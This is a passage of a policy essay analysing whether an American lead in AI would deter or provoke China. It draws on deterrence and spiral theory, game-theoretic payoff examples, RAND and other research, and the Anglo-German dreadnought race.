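Scharre (2021) argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that military competition in AI is not an arms race. He used Michael Wallace's definition, in which rivalry makes the military spending of two or more states grow abnormally fast at the same time. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year normal and put arms races above 10 per cent. In the 2020 fiscal year, the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development, or 0.7 per cent of its budget. Scharre added that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile.

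The budget figure is old, and it is weaker evidence than it looks because doubling the Pentagon's AI spending in a year would have raised its total budget by only 0.7 per cent. Wallace's test would therefore miss almost any race in military AI at that scale.

Hatz found that scholars, like Scharre, tend not to classify AI competition as a whole as an arms race, though they agree it could include one in military applications. Kot defends "arms race" as a metaphor for states that compete because each fears falling behind. Justin Sherman and Jeffrey Ding object that the phrase exaggerates the role of states, since scientists and companies in many countries develop AI together. Kot replies that governments use industrial policy and trade restrictions to decide much of what those companies can do.

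Jervis's models apply whether or not the competition in AI counts as an arms race. Scharre thought "security dilemma" described it better, and a spiral requires only that each side feels less safe and responds. China could respond by building civilian data centres that never appear in a defence budget. Scharre also warned that believing in a race could make armed forces rush. The developers of the V-22 Osprey aircraft, who were short of time, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a known aerodynamic hazard, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

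### Which leads could restrain or provoke a rival

An AI lead that a rival knows about will deter an attack only if the rival thinks it would affect the outcome. A lead in military use best meets this condition. For example, the United States could hold an exercise in which AI-guided drones find and sink landing ships, and Chinese planners would understand what that meant for an invasion of Taiwan. But they would also learn what they had to counter, and they would still be unsure whether the United States would fight.

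A lead in AI models is fairly visible but short, and it has no clear connection to any particular war. It is more likely to affect how much China spends on AI than whether China attacks.

A lead in chips lasts longer, and could persuade Chinese leaders that they cannot win a spending race. But the United States maintains this lead partly through export controls, so those leaders will find it hard to distinguish American strength from American hostility.

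A hidden lead in automated research cannot restrain anyone. If the United States revealed one, Chinese leaders would have little idea how far the lead might grow, and could easily see it as a bid for monopoly. Leaders also need less evidence to become afraid than to hold back, as the American reaction to Khrushchev's missile boasts suggests. A Chinese official who thought there was a one-in-five chance that an American laboratory was hiding a breakthrough might reasonably ask for a larger AI budget, but would have much less reason to call off a war.

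## The argument that an AI lead restrains rivals

Several influential writers on AI want the United States to get well ahead of China and stay there. Some expect a large lead to restrain China. Others argue only that it is better to be ahead than behind, which could be true even if the lead provoked China.

### Who expects a lead to restrain China

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest version of the argument in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wants the United States and its allies to have a "healthy lead" of about two years in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. His main reason is safety. A country only two months ahead would rush for fear of being overtaken, while a country two years ahead could stop for six months to make sure it controlled its systems. He also thinks the lead would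 help the United States bargain with China. Once it was clearly going to win, the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. He thinks China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology in return, because it would know it could not win.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a similar plan that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, partly by keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. It would combine the threat of military superiority with an offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better to stop competing. In an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, Amodei said he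 feared that if neither the United States nor China had a lead, it would be rational for both to keep pushing the technology forward.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) makes the most direct claim about deterrence. It describes a scenario in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and calls this overwhelming advantage "a powerful deterrent to aggression". The claim is one sentence in a paragraph that is mostly about cyber security and does not explain which attacks the lead would deter or how.

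Amodei's more recent essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), treats a lead mainly as extra time. He wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, without giving up the American lead. In the essay's passage on China, which Bauschard (2026) quotes in *The Race to What?*, he argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because a Chinese lead would put the world in grave danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he restated the plan as cooperating with China on safety while keeping the export controls.

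The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, states the government's aims. It promotes exports of American AI and endorses open-weight models. A related executive order, quoted in Turkel's *AI, National Security, and the Global Technology Race*, makes it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". According to CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, the National Security Strategy says AI "will decide the future of military power". These passages explain why the government wants to be ahead, but not how it expects China to react.

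Anthropic's paper and Amodei's 2024 essay present an AI lead as protection against attack. Amodei, in that essay, and Aschenbrenner also expect the lead to end the race on American terms, which is closer to compelling China than to deterring it. None of them argues that a lead would make Chinese leaders trust the United States more.

As an argument for restraint, the case needs six premises:

1. China has aims that it would pursue by force or pressure if it could.
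2. An AI lead gives the United States power that it can use to stop China.
3. Chinese leaders see this power and believe in it.
4. They would sooner yield than race harder or strike first.
5. The lead lasts long enough to affect their decisions.
6. The United States can convincingly promise not to exploit a China that yields.

### China's aims

Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know what China's leaders intend. He points to their record, including the detention of Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong and the threats against Taiwan. Anthropic similarly cites censorship, surveillance in Xinjiang and the hacking of foreign governments. Much of this evidence concerns how the Communist Party treats people under its rule. A government that is brutal at home can still be cautious abroad, so the threats against Taiwan and the hacking are more relevant.

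Aschenbrenner's argument depends more on the stakes than on this record. He concedes that China might behave responsibly with superintelligence, but argues that if it did not, the democracies could lose everything. Like Crowe's 1907 argument about Germany, this is a good reason not to fall behind, but it is little help in predicting how China would respond to an American lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If that is right, there is no Chinese race for an American lead to end, though the lead might still deter an attack on Taiwan.

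### Turning a lead into power

Aschenbrenner's main example of a decisive lead is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its troops had plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had roughly as many troops but was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000.

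Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress a year, a lead of two or three years would amount to 20 to 30 years, equal to the coalition's lead over Iraq. The 12 to 24 month lead in Anthropic's scenario would amount to 10 to 20 years, and the present gap of four to nine months to about three to eight years. Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if AI improved fast enough.

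Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome those too. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile China launched.

The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people.) Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed war because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population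 and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. North Korea has kept developing these weapons despite the far larger American arsenal.

To undo this, AI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks at almost the same moment, in an operation that nobody could rehearse. A single missile submarine can destroy several cities. Suppose a country has six, and AI gives an attacker a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. There is still about a one-in-four chance that at least one survives. At 99 per cent, the chance is about 6 per cent.

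The defender can also adapt, even without advanced AI of its own. It can build decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or keep submarines in inland lakes such as Lake Qinghai, where anti-submarine forces cannot reach them. If missile defences became very good, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country. Russia has already developed a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it was worried about American missile defences.

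Fearon concedes that he has no answer to some imaginable AI powers, such as the ability to brainwash a country's leaders. He also accepts that AI could improve the odds of a first strike until the other side adapted. He and Aschenbrenner therefore disagree largely about timing. Aschenbrenner imagines that military technology will change faster than China can respond, while Fearon's countermeasures are mostly ones China could begin now. Fearon has the better argument for a lead of months, because an attacker would need to be almost certain of success. After several years of the progress Aschenbrenner expects, it would be harder to be confident that any particular countermeasure still worked.

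Even if nuclear deterrents survive, an AI lead can matter in a conventional war. Fearon expects AI to favour the defender on the whole, because attackers expose themselves when they cross ground. But he thinks that if China got much better targeting before the United States did, it could disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. This supports the modest claim that it is better to be ahead.

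However, a conventional lead would not settle a crisis between nuclear powers. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less. A nuclear crisis is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. If China cared more about Taiwan than the United States did, it might outbid a militarily stronger opponent. It would also have ways to resist pressure on anything it considered vital, which might include its own AI programme. An American lead would therefore do more to make an invasion of Taiwan look likely to fail than to force China out of the AI race.

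Even in conventional war, a better model does not immediately produce a better army. Fearon points out that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, production lines and thousands of decisions about how to use it. Bauschard adds minerals, engineers and supply chains. Anthropic believes, however, that a government could use a model's new skill at targeting or coordinating drones in the field within weeks. Such speed is most plausible for software. With early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, the Firefox browser's developers fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. A state with the best models might therefore gain a lead in cyber operations almost at once, but whether it led in drones would depend on who could build them.

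### What Chinese leaders believe

Anthropic offers some evidence that people in China recognise America's AI lead. After the release of Mythos Preview, a Chinese cyber security analyst wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. Executives at leading Chinese AI companies have said they fear falling further behind for lack of computing power. Chinese officials and state media, however, have called the American export controls futile. Anthropic suspects that they say this to influence American policy. If so, we can't infer what they believe from their public statements. The fears of the analyst and executives are also only indirect evidence of what Xi Jinping thinks.

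Sarah Kreps, writing in the same RAND collection as Fearon, thinks the main danger is uncertainty about what each state can do. She argues that the riskiest period is before AGI arrives, when states know that something important is coming but cannot tell how close a rival is. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster and more open race, in her view, would shorten the period before AGI. Once AGI existed, governments could also use it to predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions. If several governments used similar simulations, their expectations might converge, and they would be less likely to start a war by mistake.

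Kreps assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published test results, the size of training runs and similar signs. She admits that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. Her case is therefore a stronger argument for openness than for speed. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argues in another chapter of the collection that speed is itself dangerous. He notes that AI companies once held models back for many months before release, while outside testing now often lasts only days or weeks. Kreps also puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage expected AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If Brundage is even roughly right, governments have little time to build the shared forecasting systems that Kreps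 describes.

Clarity also reduces fear only when the fear is mistaken. If Chinese leaders learned that an American lead was about to put their nuclear forces at risk, they would have more reason to be afraid.

Uncertainty can even restrain a rival. Fearon suggests that when both sides have AI that can penetrate military networks, neither can be sure that its own systems will work in a war. A Chinese general who suspected that American hackers were inside the command system would have a good reason to advise against invading Taiwan, even without knowing how large the American lead was.

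### Yielding, and for how long

Aschenbrenner says that if Chinese leaders believed in a large American lead, bargaining would be their only option. But in the same chapter he predicts "tremendous" incentives for first strikes, and the deal he proposes is partly meant to prevent a last-ditch attempt at sabotage. He also expects China to make an extraordinary effort to catch up once it takes superintelligence seriously. He thinks it could steal the methods it lacked and build larger computing clusters, since in the decade before he wrote it had added about as much electricity capacity as the whole United States has.

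His account includes both of Jervis's models, first the spiral and then deterrence. China counter-arms and may strike while the outcome is in doubt, then yields once the outcome is clear. A government that adopted his plan would have to get through the dangerous years before its lead restrained China.

Amodei's claim that a close race gives both sides a reason to push ahead is better supported. The race models described earlier back it, but in them a trailing state with little hope of catching up drops out only if it finds second place acceptable.

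The lead would also have to last, but the leading state may use it up. Aschenbrenner talks of "cashing in" part of a lead for safety, for example with a six-month delay, which would leave 18 months of a two-year lead. Today's gap in released models is smaller, so the same delay would leave at most three months and might put China two months ahead. The United States cannot use the same month of lead as both a safety margin and a threat.

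A lead in computing power might survive such a delay. Anthropic cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic thinks tighter controls could secure a 12-to-24-month lead in models, though it competes with the Chinese developers whose supplies it wants to restrict.

### A promise that a rival can believe

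Deterrence depends on reassurance, so a larger threat will not persuade Chinese leaders to yield if they expect the United States to overthrow them anyway. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists reassurance and reward, along with defence and retaliation, among the ways to prevent attacks on AI projects.

A simple calculation shows why reassurance becomes harder as a lead grows. Suppose that yielding brings the trailing state a benefit of 20 if the leader keeps its promise and a loss of D if the leader breaks it. Resisting brings a loss of R. If x is the chance that the leader breaks its promise, the trailing state does better to yield when

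x < (20 + R)/(20 + D).

The numbers below are invented:

| American lead | R | D | Trailing state yields if x is below | Its estimate of x | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 10 | 50 | 0.43 | 0.2 | Yield |
| Decisive | 60 | 200 | 0.36 | 0.5 | Resist |

Resisting is six times as bad for the trailing state in the second case, yet the state now chooses to resist. A decisive strategic advantage makes a broken promise more damaging. It also makes one more likely, because the victim can no longer punish the leader. But if resisting is as bad as being exploited (R equals D), the trailing state should yield even to a leader it completely distrusts. Aschenbrenner's prediction that China would negotiate fits that case. However, if China saw that case approaching, it would have reason to act before it arrived.

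On these assumptions, Fearon's argument implies that an American promise would be easier to believe. If China's nuclear forces remained safe, they would limit how much the United States could harm China even after China gave up the race, so D would be smaller. Those forces would therefore limit both what the United States could demand and what China would risk by agreeing.

Aschenbrenner and Fearon give Chinese leaders reasons to set x high. Aschenbrenner warns that anyone with superintelligence would find it very hard to resist using it to crush opposition. He is thinking mainly of dictators, but a Chinese official could apply the warning to an American president. Fearon writes that if AI really conferred godlike powers, no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with them.

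Amodei's 2024 plan has a more specific problem, which is that its success could mean the fall of rival governments. He suggests that democracies could use superior AI to provide information channels that autocracies could not block. He imagines dissidents everywhere with an AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped topple the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. If all went well, he writes, the result might be an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Communist Party lost power and its state fell apart in 1991, a year many Americans remember as a victory for democracy. Corr's *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (2025) welcomes the plan and describes it in stages. The benefits of AI would first be used to secure peace with Beijing, and then AI would defeat Chinese censorship and help Chinese citizens achieve democratic reforms.

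Whatever its merits, that goal undermines the bargain, because the Chinese Communist Party would give up its best means of resistance in return for benefits from a coalition that hoped to end its rule. Aschenbrenner's offer of noninterference avoids this problem, but Chinese leaders would have to believe that the offer would last through several American elections. Anthropic's paper expresses respect for the Chinese people and hope for peaceful relations, but neither is an assurance to the party that governs them.

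Technology might make such promises firmer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* mentions that advanced AI could help countries make binding commitments. Brundage suggests special hardware that could confirm certain facts about an AI system without revealing everything else. But if American AI were far ahead, Chinese inspectors might not be able to tell whether the United States had tampered with the hardware.

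Aschenbrenner would wait to make the offer until an American victory was clear. China could more easily believe an earlier offer, because it could still return to the race if the United States broke its word, but for the same reason it would be under less pressure to accept.

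## The argument that an AI lead provokes rivals

Most writers who expect an AI lead to provoke China accept, at least for the sake of argument, Aschenbrenner's assumption that superintelligence could let one state dominate all the others. But they draw the opposite conclusion, because a state that expects to lose everything has a strong reason to interfere.

The argument has four steps. The trailing state fears for its safety as the leader pulls ahead. It cannot tell whether the leader wants protection or dominance. It can respond by speeding up its own programme, stealing the leader's work or attacking it. Finally, the leader takes this response as evidence of hostility and pushes harder. A lead provokes a rival if fear makes the rival respond, but a spiral also requires the leader to react in turn.

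### A prize worth fighting over

In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. The case for racing assumes that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Later that year, in *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued entirely from these assumptions, without defending them, and asked what China would do if both were true.

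China would then see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence, and it would have to act before the project succeeded. Katzke and Futerman find only three situations in which the United States could race without a serious risk of war:

- Chinese leaders have not grasped what superintelligence would mean. In that case they are not racing to build it, and the United States has nobody to beat.
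- The United States hides its progress. This is unlikely, because China could watch the construction, the electricity use and the researchers.
- Chinese leaders think they have a good chance of winning. The race must then be close, which rules out Aschenbrenner's plan to spend part of a long lead on safety.

Better security does not solve the problem, because if China cannot steal American research, it loses a peaceful way of keeping up and has more reason to attack. As long as it can steal the research, it will keep pace, and the United States will have funded its rival's programme.

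The argument works well against someone who fully accepts both assumptions. In practice, though, Chinese leaders might take superintelligence seriously enough to spend money on it but not seriously enough to risk a war. The argument also doesn't apply to every AI lead. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that the United States could keep a general technological advantage over China without racing to superintelligence.

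Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as Rousseau's stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability r, restraint is worth 10r on average and racing is worth 2r + (1 − r), so the state should hold back whenever r is above 1/9. This is why they think inspections could be far from perfect and still support a treaty.

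The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for winning alone. Katzke and Futerman set it low because the winner might lose control of its superintelligence, or the few people who controlled it might take over the American government. An advocate of racing who discounts those dangers might set the payoff at 12. Racing would then be better whatever the rival did, and the game would no longer be a stag hunt.

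In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. They then lower two payoffs that they think advocates of racing overestimate. They lower the payoff when both states race because this raises the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone because a lead may not be decisive. In the revised game, a state gets 3 if its rival holds back, whether or not it races. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

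On these numbers alone, a state should still race unless it is certain that its rival will not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a different answer because they also claim that a rival is more likely to race against a state that is racing. Suppose the rival had an 80 per cent chance of holding back if the state held back, but only a 20 per cent chance if the state raced. Restraint is then worth 2.4 and racing 1.4. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that belief in an AI race could be a self-fulfilling prophecy.

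### What China fears and what it can tell

In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing applies John Herz's account of the security dilemma to American and Chinese competition in AI. Xiao observes that no binding treaty governs AI and that each government suspects the other. In Xiao's account, Chinese policies such as the industrial plan "Made in China 2025" led American officials to fear that the United States would lose its lead, and they responded with export controls, investment screening and a plan to win the AI race. Xiao writes that China sees these measures as an effort to contain its AI development, preserve American hegemony and deny it a legitimate right to technological progress.

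Unlike governments in the spiral model, Xiao notices that the policies of Xiao's own side alarmed the other. But the essay is limited evidence that a lead provokes rivals, because it gives one scholar's view and the complaint is about containment, not conquest. A government that feels held back may spend more and trust its rivals less without expecting to be destroyed.

Katzke and Futerman point to a fear that concerns China's survival more directly. Chinese strategists write of "asymmetric strategic stability", which requires both countries to remain vulnerable to each other. Superintelligence that protected the United States from Chinese retaliation would end this mutual vulnerability.

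IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. It also argues that China will track American AI closely and that American companies will probably be unable to keep China out. If both points are right, Chinese fear could stay modest for years and then rise quickly once American systems did what the doubters had doubted they could do.

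Whether China can tell what a lead is for depends on the kind of lead. Katzke and Futerman think outsiders could distinguish a superintelligence project from most civilian AI, because it would need the very largest data centres and the economy would not yet depend on it. If the United States were not attempting superintelligence, it could then prove it. But American companies are attempting it, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang observe in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that some of the most powerful corporations already finance such projects. The same companies also serve ordinary customers, which makes the projects harder to distinguish from civilian AI. Katzke and Futerman concede that this would become harder still if developers could train such systems across many sites or with much less computing power.

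A rival that recognised the project would still not know for certain what it was for. Katzke and Futerman think American advocates have given China and Russia clear reason to worry, and cite Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991". A Chinese official could feel threatened by that phrase without misunderstanding it.

### The response, and the response to the response

A trailing state that is short of chips may not need to overtake the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine numbered levels of AI capability, and suggest that a state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one just behind it. If so, a trailing state can protect itself by staying close, and it has a reason to keep spending even if it never expects to lead. It can also steal from AI companies, whose security Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put at two or three on a five-level scale, where only the top level would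 keep out a determined and well-resourced government.

How the leader would react is less certain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, warns that American talk of a race could goad China into one. It argues that much of the lobbying for competition comes from technology companies, and compares this with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. A visible Chinese build-up would strengthen these companies' case, much as Glaser expected a rival's new weapons to help hard-liners.

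But the United States does not always respond by pushing harder. It has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

Secrecy could make the outcome worse. Fearon thought that a general who suspected hackers inside the command system would be more cautious. Rendall and colleagues worry that a government might enter a confrontation without suspecting that an enemy had already compromised its systems, and that both sides might go to war expecting to win.

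If the fear on either side is partly mistaken, reassurance can help. Xiao proposes that the two governments agree on which areas are too sensitive for cooperation and then stop enlarging them, and cites as a precedent the understanding between Xi Jinping and President Biden that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing research on how to keep AI under control. The United States did something similar in the Cold War, when it told the Soviet Union about devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state wants its rival to lose control of superintelligence, so the leader would give up little by sharing this research. By Kydd's reasoning, however, a rival learns little about the leader's intentions from a gesture that requires little sacrifice.

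### When the fear is correct

Reassurance works by correcting a false belief. It does much less for a rival that understands the leader perfectly and fears what the leader will be able to do later. Writers on AI often treat the two situations as the same because the trailing state is afraid in both. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) shows why they differ.

War is expensive, so both sides would do better to reach the same result without fighting. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and a war would cost each 20. Fighting is worth 30 to each on average, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gave each more than 30. Fearon objected that the usual spiral argument explains why states become suspicious and buy weapons, but not why they fail to find an agreement that both would prefer to war.

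One possible reason is that a state cannot guarantee that it will keep its promises. Suppose, with the same numbers, that the leader's AI will soon raise its chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent, and that only a tenth of the value at stake comes before that change. Afterwards, a war would be worth nothing to the trailing state, so the leader could demand everything. Until then, the leader can offer at most the first tenth, which is worth 10. Fighting now is worth 30 to the trailing state, so it attacks. Both states would be better off if they kept sharing equally, but the leader would have no reason to keep a promise to do so once it was stronger.

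In this example, neither state misjudges the other, and both know the odds and would like to avoid the losses of war. The trailing state need not expect the leader to attack it. In Fearon's account, a declining state fights because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later.

Fearon found this reasoning in Germany before the First World War. German leaders accepted a serious risk of war in 1914 partly because Russian military power was growing. Russia might have wanted to promise not to push Austria too hard in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have been tempted to do so anyway, and nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon did not think this caused the war by itself, since the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

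The remedy is to limit the new strength rather than explain it. In older European diplomacy, other powers expected a state that gained territory to let them make gains too, which reduced their incentive to attack it. Fearon pointed out that a rising state can benefit from giving away some of its new power. By this logic, an American offer to share the medical benefits of AI would do little to prevent an attack, because medicines would not help China resist later demands. An offer of chips might prevent a war if China is not expansionist, but if it is, the chips would strengthen it and could make war more likely.

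### Would a state go to war over AI?

If nuclear weapons raised the trailing state's losses in a war from 20 to 60, fighting now would be worth −10, and even a bad peace would be better.

Rendall and colleagues give further reasons for doubt. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and governments with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might also fail to eliminate the rival's programme. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed state over activity that looks harmless. But they do not rule out such a war, because the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. They also think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war, because of the island's chip industry.

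Katzke and Futerman reply to such doubts by arguing that an attacker might hope to keep the war small. Both sides would want to avoid a nuclear exchange, so a cyberattack or a conventional strike could look less dangerous than waiting. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which states behind in AI regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The game is weak evidence, because players risk nothing by attacking and already know that AI is decisive in the scenario.

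Whether an AI lead provokes a rival to attack depends heavily on how likely the rival's leaders think domination is. Suppose Chinese leaders think that American domination and nuclear war would be equally bad, and that a limited strike would halve the chance of domination. If they put that chance at 80 per cent, the strike would reduce it by 40 percentage points, so it makes sense as long as they think the chance of it causing nuclear war is below 40 per cent. If they put the chance of domination at 6 per cent, the strike would reduce it by only 3 points, and a risk of nuclear war above 3 per cent would be too much.

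In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three scenarios for preventive war. They judged its probability low in absolute terms, but found that a state was more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Discussing a later version of the paper, the newsletter Import AI suggested that if leaders' belief in powerful AI raises the risk of war, it could be dangerous for policy experts to inform them about it.

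Burdette and Demelash's finding about monopolies suggests that the leader, rather than the trailing state, might attack. If the United States built AGI first, it might attack China to stop it from catching up. Fearon's reasoning also applies here, because a leader about to lose its advantage is a declining power. A trailing state could therefore be in more danger when it is about to catch up than when it is far behind.

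Two Cold War episodes give this argument some support. To show what fear of a rival's growth can lead people to contemplate, Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In both cases, however, the proposed target was the state that was behind, and no attack followed.

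### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. A state that bids for AI dominance should expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals could start with spying and covert sabotage, then move on to open cyberattacks. Strikes on data centres could follow, but would probably be unnecessary. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this already describes relations between the AI powers, because they think a large AI project is much easier to damage than to protect.

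The threat falls mainly on the leader. Aschenbrenner expected American superiority to make China give way, whereas here China's ability to do damage discourages the United States from turning a lead into a monopoly. China needs only enough skill at sabotage, not better AI models. This still follows the deterrence model, with the trailing state standing firm, but the danger described by the spiral model remains. American leaders who regard their own programme as defensive would see a threat to disable it as aggression, and might respond by hiding the programme or speeding it up.

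Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the stand-off would have to be maintained. They say governments should make clear which actions would bring which response, build large data centres away from cities, and allow enough inspection for rivals to tell a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary online service. They also advise against trying to fortify data centres, and compare this restraint with the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences.

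Three RAND researchers examined the proposal in the commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). A later essay by one of them, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates their main objections. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat is not credible. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack.

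Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer, since they expect states to rely mainly on sabotage that requires no missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that this will last. AI could help companies find and repair their weaknesses until missiles were the only threat left. A government might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed that a rival was training a decisive system there. The threat also works only on governments that already believe it. And as chips and algorithms improve, a dangerous project may eventually need no large data centre, so sabotage could delay superintelligence but not prevent it permanently.

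Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still do not reject the idea, because an unrestrained race also raises the risk of nuclear war and they cannot say which risk is greater. A delay might also give researchers time to make AI safer and governments time to negotiate. Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the stand-off to last for decades either, and they hope the danger of sabotage will push states towards inspections.

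An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that deterrence of this kind breaks down if the first state to deploy AGI wins permanently. Each side would then have a reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system first. This argument holds only if the winner can act before its rivals can stop it, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to see the project coming. IAPS partly supports this expectation, because it doubts that the United States could hide its technical progress from China. But it is easier for rivals to learn that a project exists than to know when their last chance to sabotage it will be.

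Another RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), recommends making the AI industry more resilient and developing defences against rivals' AI-enabled forces, so that the United States could avoid disaster whatever course the technology took. The aim is neither to win the AI race nor to slow it. China would have less to gain from attacking an industry that could recover quickly. But China would also be less able to stop an American bid for dominance, and Chinese leaders who expected one would find the new defences alarming.

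## What earlier arms leads and survey experiments show

No state has held an AI lead long enough to test these arguments, so both sides rely on evidence from older weapons. The closest parallels are Britain's lead in battleships after 1906 and the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. In each case, one state was clearly ahead in a new technology and a rival set out to catch up. Political scientists have also compared the outcomes of many crises and run experiments with students and with Chinese and American citizens.

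### The Anglo-German naval race

HMS *Dreadnought* joined the British fleet in December 1906. It carried ten heavy guns, where most earlier battleships had four, and its turbine engines made it faster than any of them. It gave Britain a lead in quality, but it also made Britain's large stock of older battleships second-rate. Germany could now compete in a new type of ship, and Britain had only a short head start.

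Germany, the trailing naval power, had been building a fleet to deter Britain since 1898. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the programme, wanted a fleet strong enough that Britain, even if it won a battle, would lose too many ships to face its other rivals. He did not expect to match the Royal Navy. Germany began its first dreadnoughts in the summer of 1907, and a law of 1908 set the pace at four large ships a year until 1911 and two a year after that.

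The table shows how many dreadnoughts, including the faster battlecruisers, each country put in its yearly building programme. It leaves out ships that British dominions and colonies paid for.

| Programme year | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1907 | 3 | 3 |
| 1908 | 2 | 4 |
| 1909 | 8 | 4 |
| 1910 | 5 | 4 |
| 1911 | 5 | 4 |
| 1912 | 4 | 2 |

Germany's ship orders followed its 1908 law whatever Britain did, much like the trailing state in Baliga and Sjöström's game that always pushes. In 1908 Britain ordered only two ships, partly to save money and partly in the hope of an arms agreement, and Germany ordered four. Taken alone, that year seems to fit the deterrence model, in which restraint encourages a rival. But when Britain ordered eight the next year, Germany neither gave up nor sped up.

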